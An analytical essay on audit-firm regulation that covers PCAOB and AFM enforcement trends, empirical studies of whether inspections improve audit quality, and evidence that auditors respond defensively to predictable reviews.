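In the Medicis case the firm took part in the error through its internal consultation. It is harder to decide when a firm should answer for audits its partners simply did badly. The Dutch market regulator, the AFM, tried to settle this with fines after it reviewed ten audits at each of the Big Four's Dutch firms and found serious faults in several at every firm. Dutch law requires an audit firm to ensure that its auditors follow the professional rules, and the AFM argued that the faulty audits showed the firms had failed to do so. In March 2016 it imposed fines ranging from €845,000 on PricewaterhouseCoopers to €2.23 million on Ernst & Young.

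Those two firms went to court, and in December 2017 the Rotterdam District Court annulled their fines. The court held that the faults the AFM found in a few files did not show that the firms had breached their own duty of care. The AFM appealed, apparently without success.

The court had a point about evidence, because a large firm does hundreds of audits, and three or four bad ones may have little in common beyond the firm's name. A regulator can infer more from them if several teams made the same mistake, or if the firm's reviewers saw a problem and let it pass. But if a regulator can never infer anything about a firm from its audit files, a firm with well-written policies could be hard to punish however poor its audits are.

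American law makes a similar distinction for supervisors. Section 105 allows the PCAOB to punish a firm or its managers for not reasonably supervising an auditor who breaks the rules. A manager has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and the manager followed them and had no reasonable cause to think that others weren't following them. The PCAOB can also charge a firm directly with breaching the PCAOB's quality control standards, and it has been doing so more often.

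### What the cases are about

The PCAOB completed 51 enforcement actions in 2024 and 37 in 2025. In the cases connected with auditing, which exclude matters such as late filings, fines fell from $35.5 million to $17.6 million. The 2025 total was still above the average for 2020 to 2024. The number of individuals facing sanctions in those cases fell from 25 to 12.

The PCAOB completed 31 actions in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left on 22 July at the SEC's request, and six in the remaining five months. About 98 per cent of the year's fines came before she left. *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (Forman and Karageorge, 2026), a study for the Brattle Group, another consultancy, notes that a government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November also held up enforcement. The SEC, which can bring its own cases against auditors, started two in 2025, down from seven in 2024.

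The counts are a poor guide to current enforcement work. PCAOB cases stay secret until they end, so an action published in 2025 may have begun years earlier, and a drop in completed cases could mean that staff opened fewer investigations or that the board was slower to settle them. In January 2026, the PCAOB was still announcing sanctions, in this case against a small Michigan firm, its owner and a former audit manager over one audit (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). Forman and Karageorge nevertheless expected the number of actions to drop substantially in 2026, and fines to drop further. The PCAOB's budget for the year cut enforcement funding by 15 per cent.

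The 37 actions from 2025 fall roughly into three groups, based on Cornerstone Research's figures. In 22, the PCAOB alleged violations of the auditing standards, and these are the cases that could involve a disputed judgment. Another 11 concerned only the firm's quality control system. The last four involved registration, late or missing reports, or a refusal to cooperate. In 2024, 32 of 51 actions involved the auditing standards.

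Even the 22 include many clear breaches. Forman and Karageorge found that poor documentation and a lack of due professional care were the most common charges in PCAOB actions alleging violations of auditing standards, each appearing in 48 per cent of them. A missing record is relatively easy to prove. "Due professional care" is much broader. It could cover a partner who weighed difficult evidence badly or one who hardly looked at it, and neither count separates the two.

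Most of the biggest fines have had little to do with audit judgments. The PCAOB's largest fine is the $25 million that KPMG's Dutch firm agreed to pay in April 2024, after hundreds of its staff had shared answers to internal training tests. In June 2025 the Dutch firms of Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers agreed to pay a combined $8.5 million for similar conduct. Across all 2025 cases, the median fine was $500,000 for firms accused only of quality control violations and $60,000 for firms accused only of violating auditing standards. Differences in firm size probably explain part of the gap.

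A regulator needs no expert to interpret an email containing test answers, and a late form or an altered working paper isn't much harder. A disputed judgment can require years of argument over what a reasonable auditor would have done, so a regulator with a limited budget has good reason to prefer the easier cases. As a result, published orders give auditors less guidance on when a poor judgment becomes punishable than one might expect from the number of cases. The orders also contain little information about errors in published accounts, since only one of the 2025 actions connected with auditing referred to an announced restatement.

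### The new units of 2026

The SEC has meanwhile been rebuilding its own capacity to investigate auditors. In March 2026 it formed a "SOX Group", named after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Ryan Wolfe, the chief accountant of the SEC's enforcement division, said he did not expect the group to second-guess auditors' judgments, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. The group would instead look for a "fundamental failure", such as an audit that lacked the required review by a second qualified practitioner. That would fit the SEC's recent cases against auditors. King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* describes those cases as concerned with egregious conduct, such as complicity in a client's wrongdoing or a near-total abdication of responsibility.

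On 5 August the SEC announced a larger Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit, which absorbed the SOX Group. It pursues fraud in company accounts as well as misconduct by auditors. Its head, Timothy Zimmerman, is a former deputy general counsel of the audit firm RSM US (Erroll and Baker, 2026, *SEC Enforcement Launches New Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit*). Mondaq's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting And Accounting Unit In Enforcement Division* argues that having accountants on the unit's staff signals more scrutiny of accounting judgments. But it also notes that the SEC's enforcement director has publicly described the focus as intentional misconduct that does significant harm to investors. If the unit keeps to that, it would be unlikely to pursue an auditor who made an honest but poor estimate.

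The PCAOB reorganised its own enforcement division on 10 November. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*, describes what each unit will do:

- The strategic risk unit investigates audit failures that involve signs of fraud or material accounting problems.
- The global network firm unit handles the largest accounting firms and other complex cases.
- The non-affiliated firm unit covers smaller firms.
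- The international unit pursues firms outside the United States, in cooperation with foreign regulators.
- The "Super Intelligence Unit" is to assess emerging risks from the use of superintelligence in audits of public companies, and to support its appropriate use.

The unit's stated task concerns the tools that auditors use in financial audits, not superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that far exceeds human ability. It has no role in auditing AI systems. Supporting the appropriate use of a technology is unusual work for an enforcement division and sounds closer to issuing guidance. The unit might investigate a partner who relied on an AI tool's assessment of the retailer's returns reserve and never checked its assumptions. The PCAOB would not need a new rule for that case, because existing standards hold the partner responsible for the evidence and the conclusion.

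## The case that inspection made audits better

The PCAOB completes only a few dozen enforcement actions a year. If the regime has improved audits across the market, most of the improvement must have come from auditors it has never punished. Past PCAOB leaders, investor advocates and many accounting economists believe audits have improved in this way, because they think auditors work more carefully when they know someone may read their files.

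Investors can't tell from a clean opinion how careful the audit was, and for the most part neither can the client, who pays the bill. When the clothing retailer's auditor spends several days on January's returns, the audit firm bears the cost and risks a dispute with the management it deals with, while the benefit goes to investors who will never hear about it. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, point out that if nobody can observe quality, companies may choose auditors on price. The threat of lawsuits and scandal gives auditors some reason to be careful, but these mainly follow visible audit failures. Inspectors can also find fault with an audit that nobody has complained about.

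### What a chance of inspection is worth

Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, turn this reasoning into a model. An audit firm chooses between high and low effort, which the regulator can't observe directly. The chance of a published finding is q × π. Here π is the chance that the firm's work is deficient, which falls when the firm makes more effort, and q is the chance that inspectors detect and report a deficiency that exists. If a finding costs the firm θ and the extra effort costs η, then in any single year the effort pays for itself when

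θ × q × (π with low effort − π with high effort) > η.

Suppose extra work would cost a firm $200,000 and cut the chance of a deficiency from 50 to 20 per cent. If inspectors catch one deficiency in five, the chance of a published finding falls from 10 to 4 per cent. If the firm expects a finding to cost it $3 million in lost business and repairs, that reduction is worth $180,000, slightly less than the extra work costs.

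But the PCAOB also watches firms with recent findings more closely. If closer scrutiny in later years would cost this firm another $1 million, avoiding a finding is worth $4 million. The same six points are then worth $240,000, so the firm does the work. Liu and Matsuno call this effect of future scrutiny "dynamic deterrence".

Because the terms multiply, frequent inspections achieve little if inspectors can't recognise poor work, or if a finding has almost no consequences for the firm. The model also takes the PCAOB's idea of a deficiency as given. A firm that wants to avoid findings will do whatever inspectors look for, whether or not it helps catch errors.

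### Separating inspection from the other reforms

So much changed in American accounting after 2002 that comparing audits before and after the PCAOB's creation proves little about the effect of inspection. Most researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by inspection with the change in an unaffected group.

In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of companies whose auditors the PCAOB is about to inspect restate their accounts, compared with 12 per cent of companies whose auditors it can't inspect. A few years later, the figures are 6 and 11 per cent. The restatement rate has fallen by four points in the inspected group and one point in the other, so the estimated effect of inspection is a three-point fall. Different starting levels don't bias this estimate, and neither does a recession that affects both groups, provided that the two rates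 would have changed by the same number of points without inspection.

The comparison is unreliable if something else changed for only one group at the same time. Sarbanes-Oxley required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts from August 2002, and new rules on independent audit committees took effect in April 2003. Both changes applied to American companies and to foreign companies listed in the United States. But section 404(b), which requires an auditor's opinion on internal control, applied to larger American companies from November 2004 and to the larger foreign ones only from July 2006 or July 2007. The PCAOB began its first full inspections in 2004, so a researcher who compares American with foreign companies over those years could easily credit the inspectors with an improvement that came from section 404(b).

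Other problems would make inspection look less effective than it was. Auditors may improve before the inspectors arrive, and a foreign affiliate of a large American firm may copy the new methods even though nobody inspects it.

### Whether investors trusted the accounts more

Gipper and colleagues (2020) tested whether inspection made investors trust reported profits more. If it did, a surprise in those profits should move the share price further. The researchers compared 4,289 American companies with 579 foreign companies that were also listed in the United States but whose auditors the first inspections did not cover.

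In the 2016 draft by Gipper and colleagues, the American companies' share prices moved about 79 cents more for each dollar per share of unexpected earnings than they would have without inspection, averaged over four possible starting dates. The researchers couldn't distinguish the change from chance after the fieldwork for the limited inspections of 2003, but the increase was between $1.15 and $1.60 after the first full inspections. Almost all of the increase came from profitable companies, as the researchers expected, because investors respond little to the exact size of a loss.

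The researchers calculated that the 79 cents is equivalent to a fall in a company's cost of equity capital, the return its shareholders demand, from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent. Such a fall would raise the value of a company with steady profits by almost 8 per cent, or $79 million for a company worth $1 billion. It is hard to believe that a change in audit oversight alone could have so large an effect. The calculation assumes that every earnings surprise lasts forever, which the researchers admit is a simplification, so it's better to treat the figure as a rough indication of scale.

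They also checked whether section 404(b) explained the result. Smaller American companies didn't have to comply with it, so they should have shown little or no change if it were responsible. But their share prices responded by an extra $1.14, compared with $0.87 for the larger companies, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase also wasn't concentrated among former Arthur Andersen clients, which had the most reason to win back investors' confidence after Enron.

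Small audit firms allowed a cleaner test because the PCAOB phased in their inspections over three years. Gipper and colleagues could compare clients of firms already inspected with clients of similar American firms not yet inspected. The other reforms mostly reached these companies at different times. The share price response rose by $1.06 after the PCAOB published a firm's first report. This is probably the study's best evidence that inspection itself made the difference, although it rests on only 918 annual observations.

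Investors can be wrong about how much to trust a set of accounts, so the study doesn't directly show that the accounts became more accurate. Two of the three researchers had advisory or research positions at the PCAOB, though the data they used were public.

### Auditors the PCAOB could not inspect

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits an SEC-registered company, wherever the firm is based, but some governments have refused to allow inspections. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used those refusals to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Both groups audited foreign companies registered with the SEC.

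Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection did better work, whether or not their own country had an audit regulator. His evidence includes more reports of internal control weaknesses and more going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. An auditor who wants to keep a client happy has reason to avoid both.

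Governments don't refuse inspectors at random. A country that keeps the PCAOB out may also have stricter secrecy laws or weaker investor protection, and those could affect audits in other ways over time. The two groups were similar at the start, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

Investors seem to have noticed the difference. *Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* (2020), a difference-in-differences study of foreign companies registered with the SEC, found a lower cost of capital where the auditor's country allowed inspections. The reduction was smaller for companies with better governance, as one would expect if inspection partly makes up for weak supervision inside a company.

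Researchers can also avoid the overlap with Sarbanes-Oxley by studying companies that the Act doesn't cover. Many foreign audit firms have some clients listed in the United States and many more that aren't. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) examined the clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. They found that audit quality improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff compares companies of this kind with similar companies and also builds on the finding that their reporting improved.

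These companies had no new American rules to follow, so neither section 404(b) nor executive certification can easily explain the improvement. Fung and colleagues' finding also suggests that auditors learn from inspections. If auditors had improved only because they feared a bad report, most of the change should have come before the inspectors arrived.

### Internal control audits after 2010

The PCAOB later changed what its inspectors looked for, which gave researchers another opportunity to study the effects of inspection. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors issued fewer and fewer adverse opinions on internal control, meaning opinions that a company had at least one material weakness. Over the same period, more companies with clean opinions on internal control turned out to have misstated their accounts. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its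 inspectors to look harder at whether firms had enough evidence for these opinions.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined how firms responded to inspection. They had no uninspected firms to compare against, so they used differences in how heavily inspectors criticised each firm's internal control audits from year to year. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected every firm in the same year. If the criticism worked, a firm that received more of it should have changed more.

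Inspection improved audits of internal controls. Firms with higher deficiency rates in these audits went on to issue more adverse opinions. DeFond and Lennox found that the firms gave more of them to companies whose accounts contained misstatements at the time. Those companies deserved adverse opinions, which suggests that the firms weren't just being harsher with every client to look strict.

It was not obvious that inspections would improve audits. A firm is more likely to lose a client if it issues an adverse opinion or raises its fee to pay for extra work. Inspectors also choose most audits for their risk, so the faults they find may not be typical of the firm. DeFond and Lennox wrote that researchers had generally found little evidence that inspections improved audits in the United States. By 2022, Hanlon and Shroff thought that, on balance, the evidence pointed to an improvement.

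### What firms do after an inspection

Kellogg Insight reports a study by Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher who worked at the PCAOB for two years and had access to its confidential inspection data from 2003 to 2013. For the eight largest firms, he also had audit teams' hours from 2008 to 2013, whereas most other researchers have to infer effort from fees or clients' accounts.

When an audit received a Part I finding, the firm spent 9 per cent more hours on the same client the following year, relative to audits that the PCAOB hadn't inspected. Partners spent 20 per cent more. Two years later, the client was less likely to restate its accounts. The improvement was largest where the firm had also received a Part II criticism of its quality control system. Aobdia thinks the partners' hours count against the complaint that findings are only about paperwork, since a firm could leave paperwork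 to junior staff.

When an audit passed inspection, its quality fell the next year, and the hours spent on it fell the year after that. Aobdia suggests that teams relaxed because the PCAOB was less likely to choose the same audit again soon, or because they decided they had been doing more work than necessary. This happened less at firms that specialised in the client's industry, whose clients expect more of them. Because 72 per cent of the inspected audits passed, the drawback affected more audits than the benefit did. Aobdia still believes the net effect was positive, partly because inspectors looked at only about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits that each of the largest firms carried out every year. He recommends some random inspections, so that an auditor who has just passed can't assume the next audit won't be inspected.

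Some of these changes might have happened anyway. An audit that fails inspection is more likely than average to have been done in a bad year, perhaps because the team was short of staff, and the next year's audit would tend to be better even without the inspection. An audit that passes may have been done in an unusually good year. Aobdia also found that auditors spent more hours on audits the PCAOB hadn't inspected if the same partner, or another team in the same office, had received a finding, which is harder to explain by good and bad years.

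A single inspection finding can lead to corrections at other companies. In the 2004 inspections, the PCAOB found that five of Deloitte's clients had misapplied an accounting rule on which debts count as current liabilities, broadly those due within a year. Deloitte then checked its other clients and found the same mistake at three more. The PCAOB also told other audit firms about the problem, which led to further restatements. Gipper and colleagues count 84 restatements that the PCAOB disclosed in connection with inspection findings between 2003 and 2005, though they caution that inspections didn't necessarily cause all of them.

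### What inspectors say about their own work

To find out which parts of an audit change, Hanlon and Shroff surveyed 170 inspectors from public oversight bodies in 20 countries, about 27 per cent of those bodies' inspection staff. The table shows the share who said auditors "frequently" or "very frequently" responded to inspectors' feedback in each way.

| Response by auditors | Share of inspectors |
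|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Training across the firm | 83% |
| More testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of management's estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the firm's own quality reviews | 62% |
| Removing weaker partners from audits of public companies | 39% |
| Changes to how the firm pays partners | 30% |

Inspectors thought publicity was the main reason for these changes. Eighty per cent agreed that auditors respond to avoid criticism in an inspection report, and 74 per cent that they respond to avoid enforcement and fines. Yet most countries don't allow their regulator to publish findings about named audit firms. Fifty-seven per cent of inspectors thought that auditors who ignore feedback do so because they regard the mistake as a one-off. Many also thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about improving quality.

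These answers come from regulators rating their own work, and Hanlon and Shroff acknowledge that people who choose to work as inspectors may think too well of inspection. Auditors describe its effects much less favourably. The researchers checked the answers against discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that depends on managers' estimates and that its ordinary business doesn't explain. Large discretionary accruals, in either direction, can be a sign of manipulated profits. Inspections reduced their size more in countries where inspectors reported more testing, more training and closer scrutiny of estimates. This makes it less likely that the inspectors were just flattering themselves, although a comparison of only 20 countries can't be very precise.

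The inspectors were also willing to report cheating. Only 8 per cent said auditors never "fix" finished audit files before an inspection, and another 48 per cent said it was rare. A third said auditors never obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections. Inspection had less effect on accruals in countries where inspectors suspected such leaks, as one would expect if auditors who know which files the regulator will choose can neglect the rest.

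The most common change in the table was better documentation, which more auditors reported than more testing. It was also the cheapest change, and a regulator that reads files can mistake it for a better audit.

### Higher fees and fewer small firms

Thorough audits take more hours, and companies pay for at least some of the extra time. DeFond and Lennox found that audit fees rose along with inspectors' criticism of internal control audits. They interpret the increase as a sign that audit firms did costly extra work, but a client whose accounts were already correct may not think that work was worth paying for.

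Tanyi and Litt (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, studied small and midsize audit firms, excluding the Big Four, from 2000 to 2011. They compared firms with more than 100 clients, which the PCAOB inspects every year, with smaller firms, which it inspects every three years. Before inspections began, the two groups' clients paid similar fees and were about equally likely to misstate their accounts. Afterwards, clients of the firms inspected every year had significantly fewer misstatements and paid significantly higher fees. They were also less likely to report profits that just met analysts' forecasts, a common sign that management has adjusted the figures. When a firm grew enough to move from three-yearly to yearly inspection, its clients' reporting quality and fees both rose.

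Part of the difference may come from which clients firms choose. Tanyi and Litt found that firms facing yearly inspection became more likely to drop risky clients and take on safe ones, which improves a firm's record even if its auditing stays the same. They matched similar companies to allow for this and still found a difference. But risky companies still need an auditor, and some may move to firms that inspectors visit less often. Aobdia found that the larger firms also became more likely to stop auditing a client after a Part I finding, either because the client left or because the firm dropped a client that was difficult to audit.

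Some small firms stopped auditing listed companies. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley had improved audit quality by pushing small, low-quality firms out of this market. Liu and Matsuno attribute the departures more specifically to inspections. Average audit quality rises when the worst firms leave, even if the remaining firms change nothing. But the departing firms' clients have to find new auditors, and small companies may well have to pay more.

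None of these studies adds up all the costs and benefits. Gipper and colleagues say that theirs provides no evidence of a net benefit. The PCAOB's budget is easy to find, but it is hard to put a value on a misstatement that an auditor prevented, or to work out how much of each fee increase paid for useful testing.

### Recent studies

Two papers from 2026 extend this research, but neither settles whether inspection still improves audits. *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation on Corporate Tax Planning Effectiveness* (Blann, Goldman and Kleppe, 2026) uses the gradual start of inspections, as Gipper and colleagues did, to study income tax. The PCAOB had said early on that it would pay close attention to how firms audited tax. The researchers found that clients' tax accounting and tax planning both improved after their auditor's first year of exposure to inspection. They think auditors learned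 more about tax to satisfy inspectors and passed some of that knowledge on to clients.

The improvement in tax accounting fits the older results and a 2021 study by Khurana and colleagues, which Blann and colleagues cite as evidence that inspection raised audit quality, especially at larger firms. The improvement in tax planning is a more doubtful benefit because, as Blann and colleagues note, it may make a company's accounts harder to interpret. They also concede they can't completely rule out other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley as the cause. Their data end before the PCAOB began choosing some audits at random in 2016, so the study can't show how auditors respond to inspection as it works now.

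Liu and Matsuno have so far published only a proposal for testing their model, without results. They plan to estimate how much firms will spend to avoid a finding, then simulate how auditors would behave if the PCAOB scrutinized every firm equally, regardless of its record. The simulation bears directly on the problem Aobdia found, because a regulator that goes easier on firms with clean records rewards careful work but may also give those firms a reason to relax.

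## The case that inspection made auditors defensive

Many practising auditors accept that inspection changed how they work but doubt that all of the change was useful. Inspection reports list deficiencies but not good judgments, so auditors who want to stay out of them have reason to focus on what a reviewer will check, even when the accounts are more likely to be wrong elsewhere. This is defensive auditing, meaning work done mainly to pass a later review.

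The complaint dates from the PCAOB's early years. Glover, Prawitt and Taylor (2009), in *Audit Standard Setting and Inspection for U.S. Public Companies*, called the board's approach to setting standards and inspecting audits "inefficient and dysfunctional". They blamed its early choices, incentives, composition and structure, so they thought it needed fundamental change, not just better inspectors.

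Professional bodies still argue that inspection makes auditors defensive. Allison Henry, of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants, writes that auditors now focus more on satisfying regulatory checklists than on exercising judgment. She blames larger fines, an aggressive programme of new standards and an opaque inspection process, and notes that 19 firms stopped auditing SEC-registered companies between 2023 and 2024. The departures are weak evidence for her view, because audits may improve on average when poor firms leave. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the PCAOB staff who write the standards largely lack recent experience of auditing public companies.

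### What an hour of work is worth

A hypothetical calculation shows why a sensible auditor might behave this way. The clothing retailer's audit team has one hour left before the partner signs. The team could spend that hour writing a fuller explanation of the returns reserve or looking into a large December sale to a distributor nobody on the team has heard of.

Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* estimates that the PCAOB inspected about 9 per cent of American listed companies' audits in 2018. Suppose a finding would cost the firm $2 million, and an hour of writing cuts the chance of a finding by one percentage point if inspectors choose the audit. That hour is then worth 0.09 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $1,800, to the firm.

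Now suppose that an hour spent on the distributor has a one in 1,000 chance of uncovering a material misstatement that the team would otherwise miss. A missed misstatement has a 30 per cent chance of coming to light later, which would cost the firm $4 million in lawsuits, fines and lost clients. The hour is worth 0.001 × 0.3 × $4 million, or $1,200, to the firm, which still does better by spending the hour writing. If the misstatement would cost investors $30 million, the same hour spent on the distributor is worth $30,000 to them.

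If the chance of inspection falls below 6 per cent, even the firm does better to spend the hour on the distributor. The same is true if inspectors are good at noticing risks that a team ignored. Suppose an hour on the distributor also cuts the chance of a finding by half a percentage point. That adds $900 to the hour's value, bringing it to $2,100, so the firm should investigate the sale.

The critics' argument therefore requires both that inspectors read files and that they are much better at spotting a thin explanation than a question the auditor never asked. That is plausible, since a file contains little about a risk that nobody considered. The calculation also assumes that the extra hour of writing does nothing for investors, which defenders of documentation dispute.

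### How auditors describe inspection

*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews, collected between 2012 and 2017 from auditors of various ranks and firms. The researchers asked how auditors anticipate an inspection, experience it and deal with the consequences. Respondents described inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury, so the researchers compare the process to a trial. Inspectors demand documents, question the team and reach a verdict by criteria they control. A team that fails then works under closer supervision, which the researchers liken to probation.

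The auditors thought this process had improved audit quality. They also said that passing inspections had become so important that auditors and firms managed how they appeared to inspectors and adopted practices the researchers call "functionally stupid". Teams documented too much, and some thought less critically because they had come to treat the audit as a checklist.

Some respondents also believed that being a good auditor now came at the expense of being a good accountant. The emphasis on audit procedure left less room for technical accounting, and Westermann and colleagues warn that audits could eventually suffer too. For example, the retailer's team might flawlessly record how it tested the returns reserve but miss that the company had used the wrong accounting rule to calculate it. Ernst & Young's auditors got the accounting rule wrong at Medicis, although the firm's own reviewers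 noticed the error.

Auditors and inspectors also disagreed about where the risks lay. Westermann and colleagues think they disagreed because inspectors start from the PCAOB's standards, while auditors start from their firm's method. Respondents reported stress beyond the usual pressure of budgets and fees, and some feared that this stress would make it harder to recruit and keep talented people.

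These opinions come from people with an obvious interest in lighter inspection, and 20 interviews can't establish how common box-ticking is. Their admission that quality improved is more persuasive because it goes against that interest. It also fits the large-sample studies that found better reporting after inspection. Their complaints about box-ticking don't contradict those studies, because quality can rise on average even if auditors waste some of the extra effort.

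Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019), in *U.S. Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, interviewed 20 experienced auditors about why they comply. They used a theory from research on regulation in which people obey an authority because they either fear its power or trust it. The auditors said their desire for a clean inspection report had substantially changed their audit procedures and quality control. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, 78 per cent of the inspectors surveyed also said auditors often adjust their general audit procedures.

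But the auditors in Johnson and colleagues' study didn't seem to trust the PCAOB much, and they questioned parts of the inspection process and what inspectors expected of them. The researchers conclude that auditors comply because they fear enforcement rather than because they share the PCAOB's view of a good audit. Some auditors also said they weighed the costs of compliance against the benefits, and the researchers infer that compliance could fall if auditors come to see the costs as higher relative to the benefits.

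That inference matters more now than it did in 2019, because fines in the PCAOB's audit cases halved between 2024 and 2025. If auditors worked harder mainly out of fear, some of the extra effort should disappear as enforcement weakens. Trust in the regulator might replace fear as a motive. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent more than four decades in the audit profession and promised in June 2026 that the board would value the experience of people who had done the work, according to *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. It is too early to know whether auditors who trust their regulator more will also audit more carefully.

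### Preparing for the expected review

If auditors put their effort where a reviewer will look, they should work harder on the audits they expect to be reviewed. Researchers could test this because large firms inspect a selection of their own finished audits, separately from the PCAOB. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that these internal inspections are often predictable. Aobdia's *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, a seminar paper using confidential PCAOB data, explains that partners could foresee both the year of their inspection and the client the firm would pick. If a firm reviewed every partner once in three years and usually chose the partner's largest client, for example, the partner could work out both without a leak.

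Aobdia and Petacchi report that audit teams put extra effort into the audits their firm went on to inspect, which made a good rating more likely, and that the teams cut back once they had the rating. An earlier draft of the study, *Do Audit Firms’ Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, reports that effort returned to its pre-inspection level and that a bad rating led to more effort on the same client for several years.

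The published study also found some evidence that the client's financial reporting improved in the year of the inspection, so teams that expect a reviewer apparently do some useful work as well as tidying the file. In the earlier draft, however, the extra effort improved reporting only at firms with effective internal inspection programmes. At firms with ineffective ones, it probably consisted largely of excessive documentation. These findings are some of the best evidence for the critics because they come from records of what teams did, not from what auditors say about themselves. They also suggest that whether the preparation is wasted depends on the quality of the reviewer.

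Predictable inspections also make the ratings misleading. If a partner has five clients and prepares one of those audits for review, a good rating for it is weak evidence about the other four. The PCAOB may soon face this problem too. *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Logothetis wants the PCAOB to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients and areas of the accounts. If those assessments draw on internal inspection ratings, they may steer the PCAOB away from audits where a team did good work for only one year.

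PCAOB inspections are harder to predict, but in a survey cited by Bhaskar, most American audit partners said they try to work out in advance which audits the PCAOB will choose. In the same research, auditors said inspection findings had hurt their pay, promotion prospects and reputation. Jeanette Franzel, a PCAOB board member, said in 2013 that she would be concerned if partners set staffing and hours by the likelihood of inspection, and asked what was happening on the audits "that partners think are not being inspected".

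Bhaskar tested that worry in a laboratory experiment. Participants played an auditor with two clients, one more likely than the other to have a material misstatement. Over 20 rounds, they decided how much costly effort to spend on each client and whether to issue a clean report. More effort gave them a better but still imperfect signal of whether the accounts were wrong. Issuing an adverse report reduced their payoff, but issuing a clean report that turned out to be wrong reduced it much more. Half the conditions included inspections, which were more likely to reach the riskier client and carried penalties for too little effort. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that the same choices earned the most money with and without inspections.

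Inspections increased effort only on the riskier client. On the safer client, participants made more bad decisions than without inspections. Bhaskar counted a decision as bad when the participant gave a clean report despite a signal that the accounts were very probably wrong. Her analysis suggests that the prospect of inspection made participants anxious and drew their attention to the riskier client, and that they then used poorer rules of thumb for the safer one.

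A laboratory game leaves out most of what keeps real auditors careful, such as colleagues, reviewers and the risk of losing a licence. A supplementary experiment with looser limits on effort suggested that the harm to safer clients occurs only when resources are tight, but many audit teams are short of time at year-end. A study of average quality could easily miss the effect, because the average may still go up if inspection improves the audits of risky companies and makes the audits of safe ones slightly worse.

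More random selection might help because partners can't prepare for it, but Bhaskar warns that it could backfire. Auditors who face a high risk of inspection and feel unable to manage it may become more anxious and make worse decisions.

### When scepticism finds nothing

An auditor who spends an hour on the unknown distributor also risks a poor rating. Most odd-looking transactions have an innocent explanation, so a junior auditor who investigates one will usually go over budget and find nothing, and the supervisor who set the budget will later rate the junior's work.

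Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how supervisors respond. The outcome effect is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew at the time. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated the experiment with 89 audit seniors, who run the day-to-day work of an audit team. The seniors came from two of the eight largest international firms and averaged 3.9 years' experience.

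The seniors read about Sam, a junior auditor at a manufacturing company. Sam notices that revenue in the sporting goods division has grown by about 7 per cent while the division's workforce and floor space have each shrunk by about 20 per cent. Sam investigates, going well over budget, and finds that the mismatch arose because the division had moved some operations overseas. Half the seniors read that the accounts were correct, and the other half that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early, a significant misstatement.

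Sam saw the same warning sign and responded the same way in both versions. On a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 meant Sam met expectations, the seniors rated Sam 3.26 on average when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when Sam didn't. The 2016 experiment, with 96 seniors from one firm, had produced almost the same averages, 3.18 and 1.69, under comparable conditions.

Brazel and colleagues say that supervisors "penalize" scepticism that finds nothing. The word is a little strong for a score of 1.65, which is still above expectations. But firms compare juniors with one another for pay and promotion, so even a good score can hurt someone if it is lower than their peers' scores. The experiment also didn't include a version of Sam who noticed the discrepancy and ignored it, so it can't show whether a junior would have done better by keeping quiet.

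Several attempts to remove the gap have failed. In the 2016 experiment, neither consulting the supervisor nor stronger support from the company's audit committee made much difference. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) notes that the effect persisted even when the supervisor had approved the extra work. In 2019 the researchers added a written explanation to the budget file for some of the seniors. It described the discrepancy, cited the auditing standards that called for more work and listed what Sam had done. When Sam found nothing, the average was 1.67 with the explanation and 1.63 without it.

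Rewarding auditors for scepticism can also backfire. NC State (2021) summarises three experiments by Brazel and two other researchers on rewards for appropriate scepticism that adds costs but finds no misstatement. Auditors who received such a reward could become less sceptical on the next task, even when it contained warning signs. The researchers' explanation is that the reward feels like an unexpected gain, and people who are ahead tend to avoid risks, such as another investigation that might find nothing.

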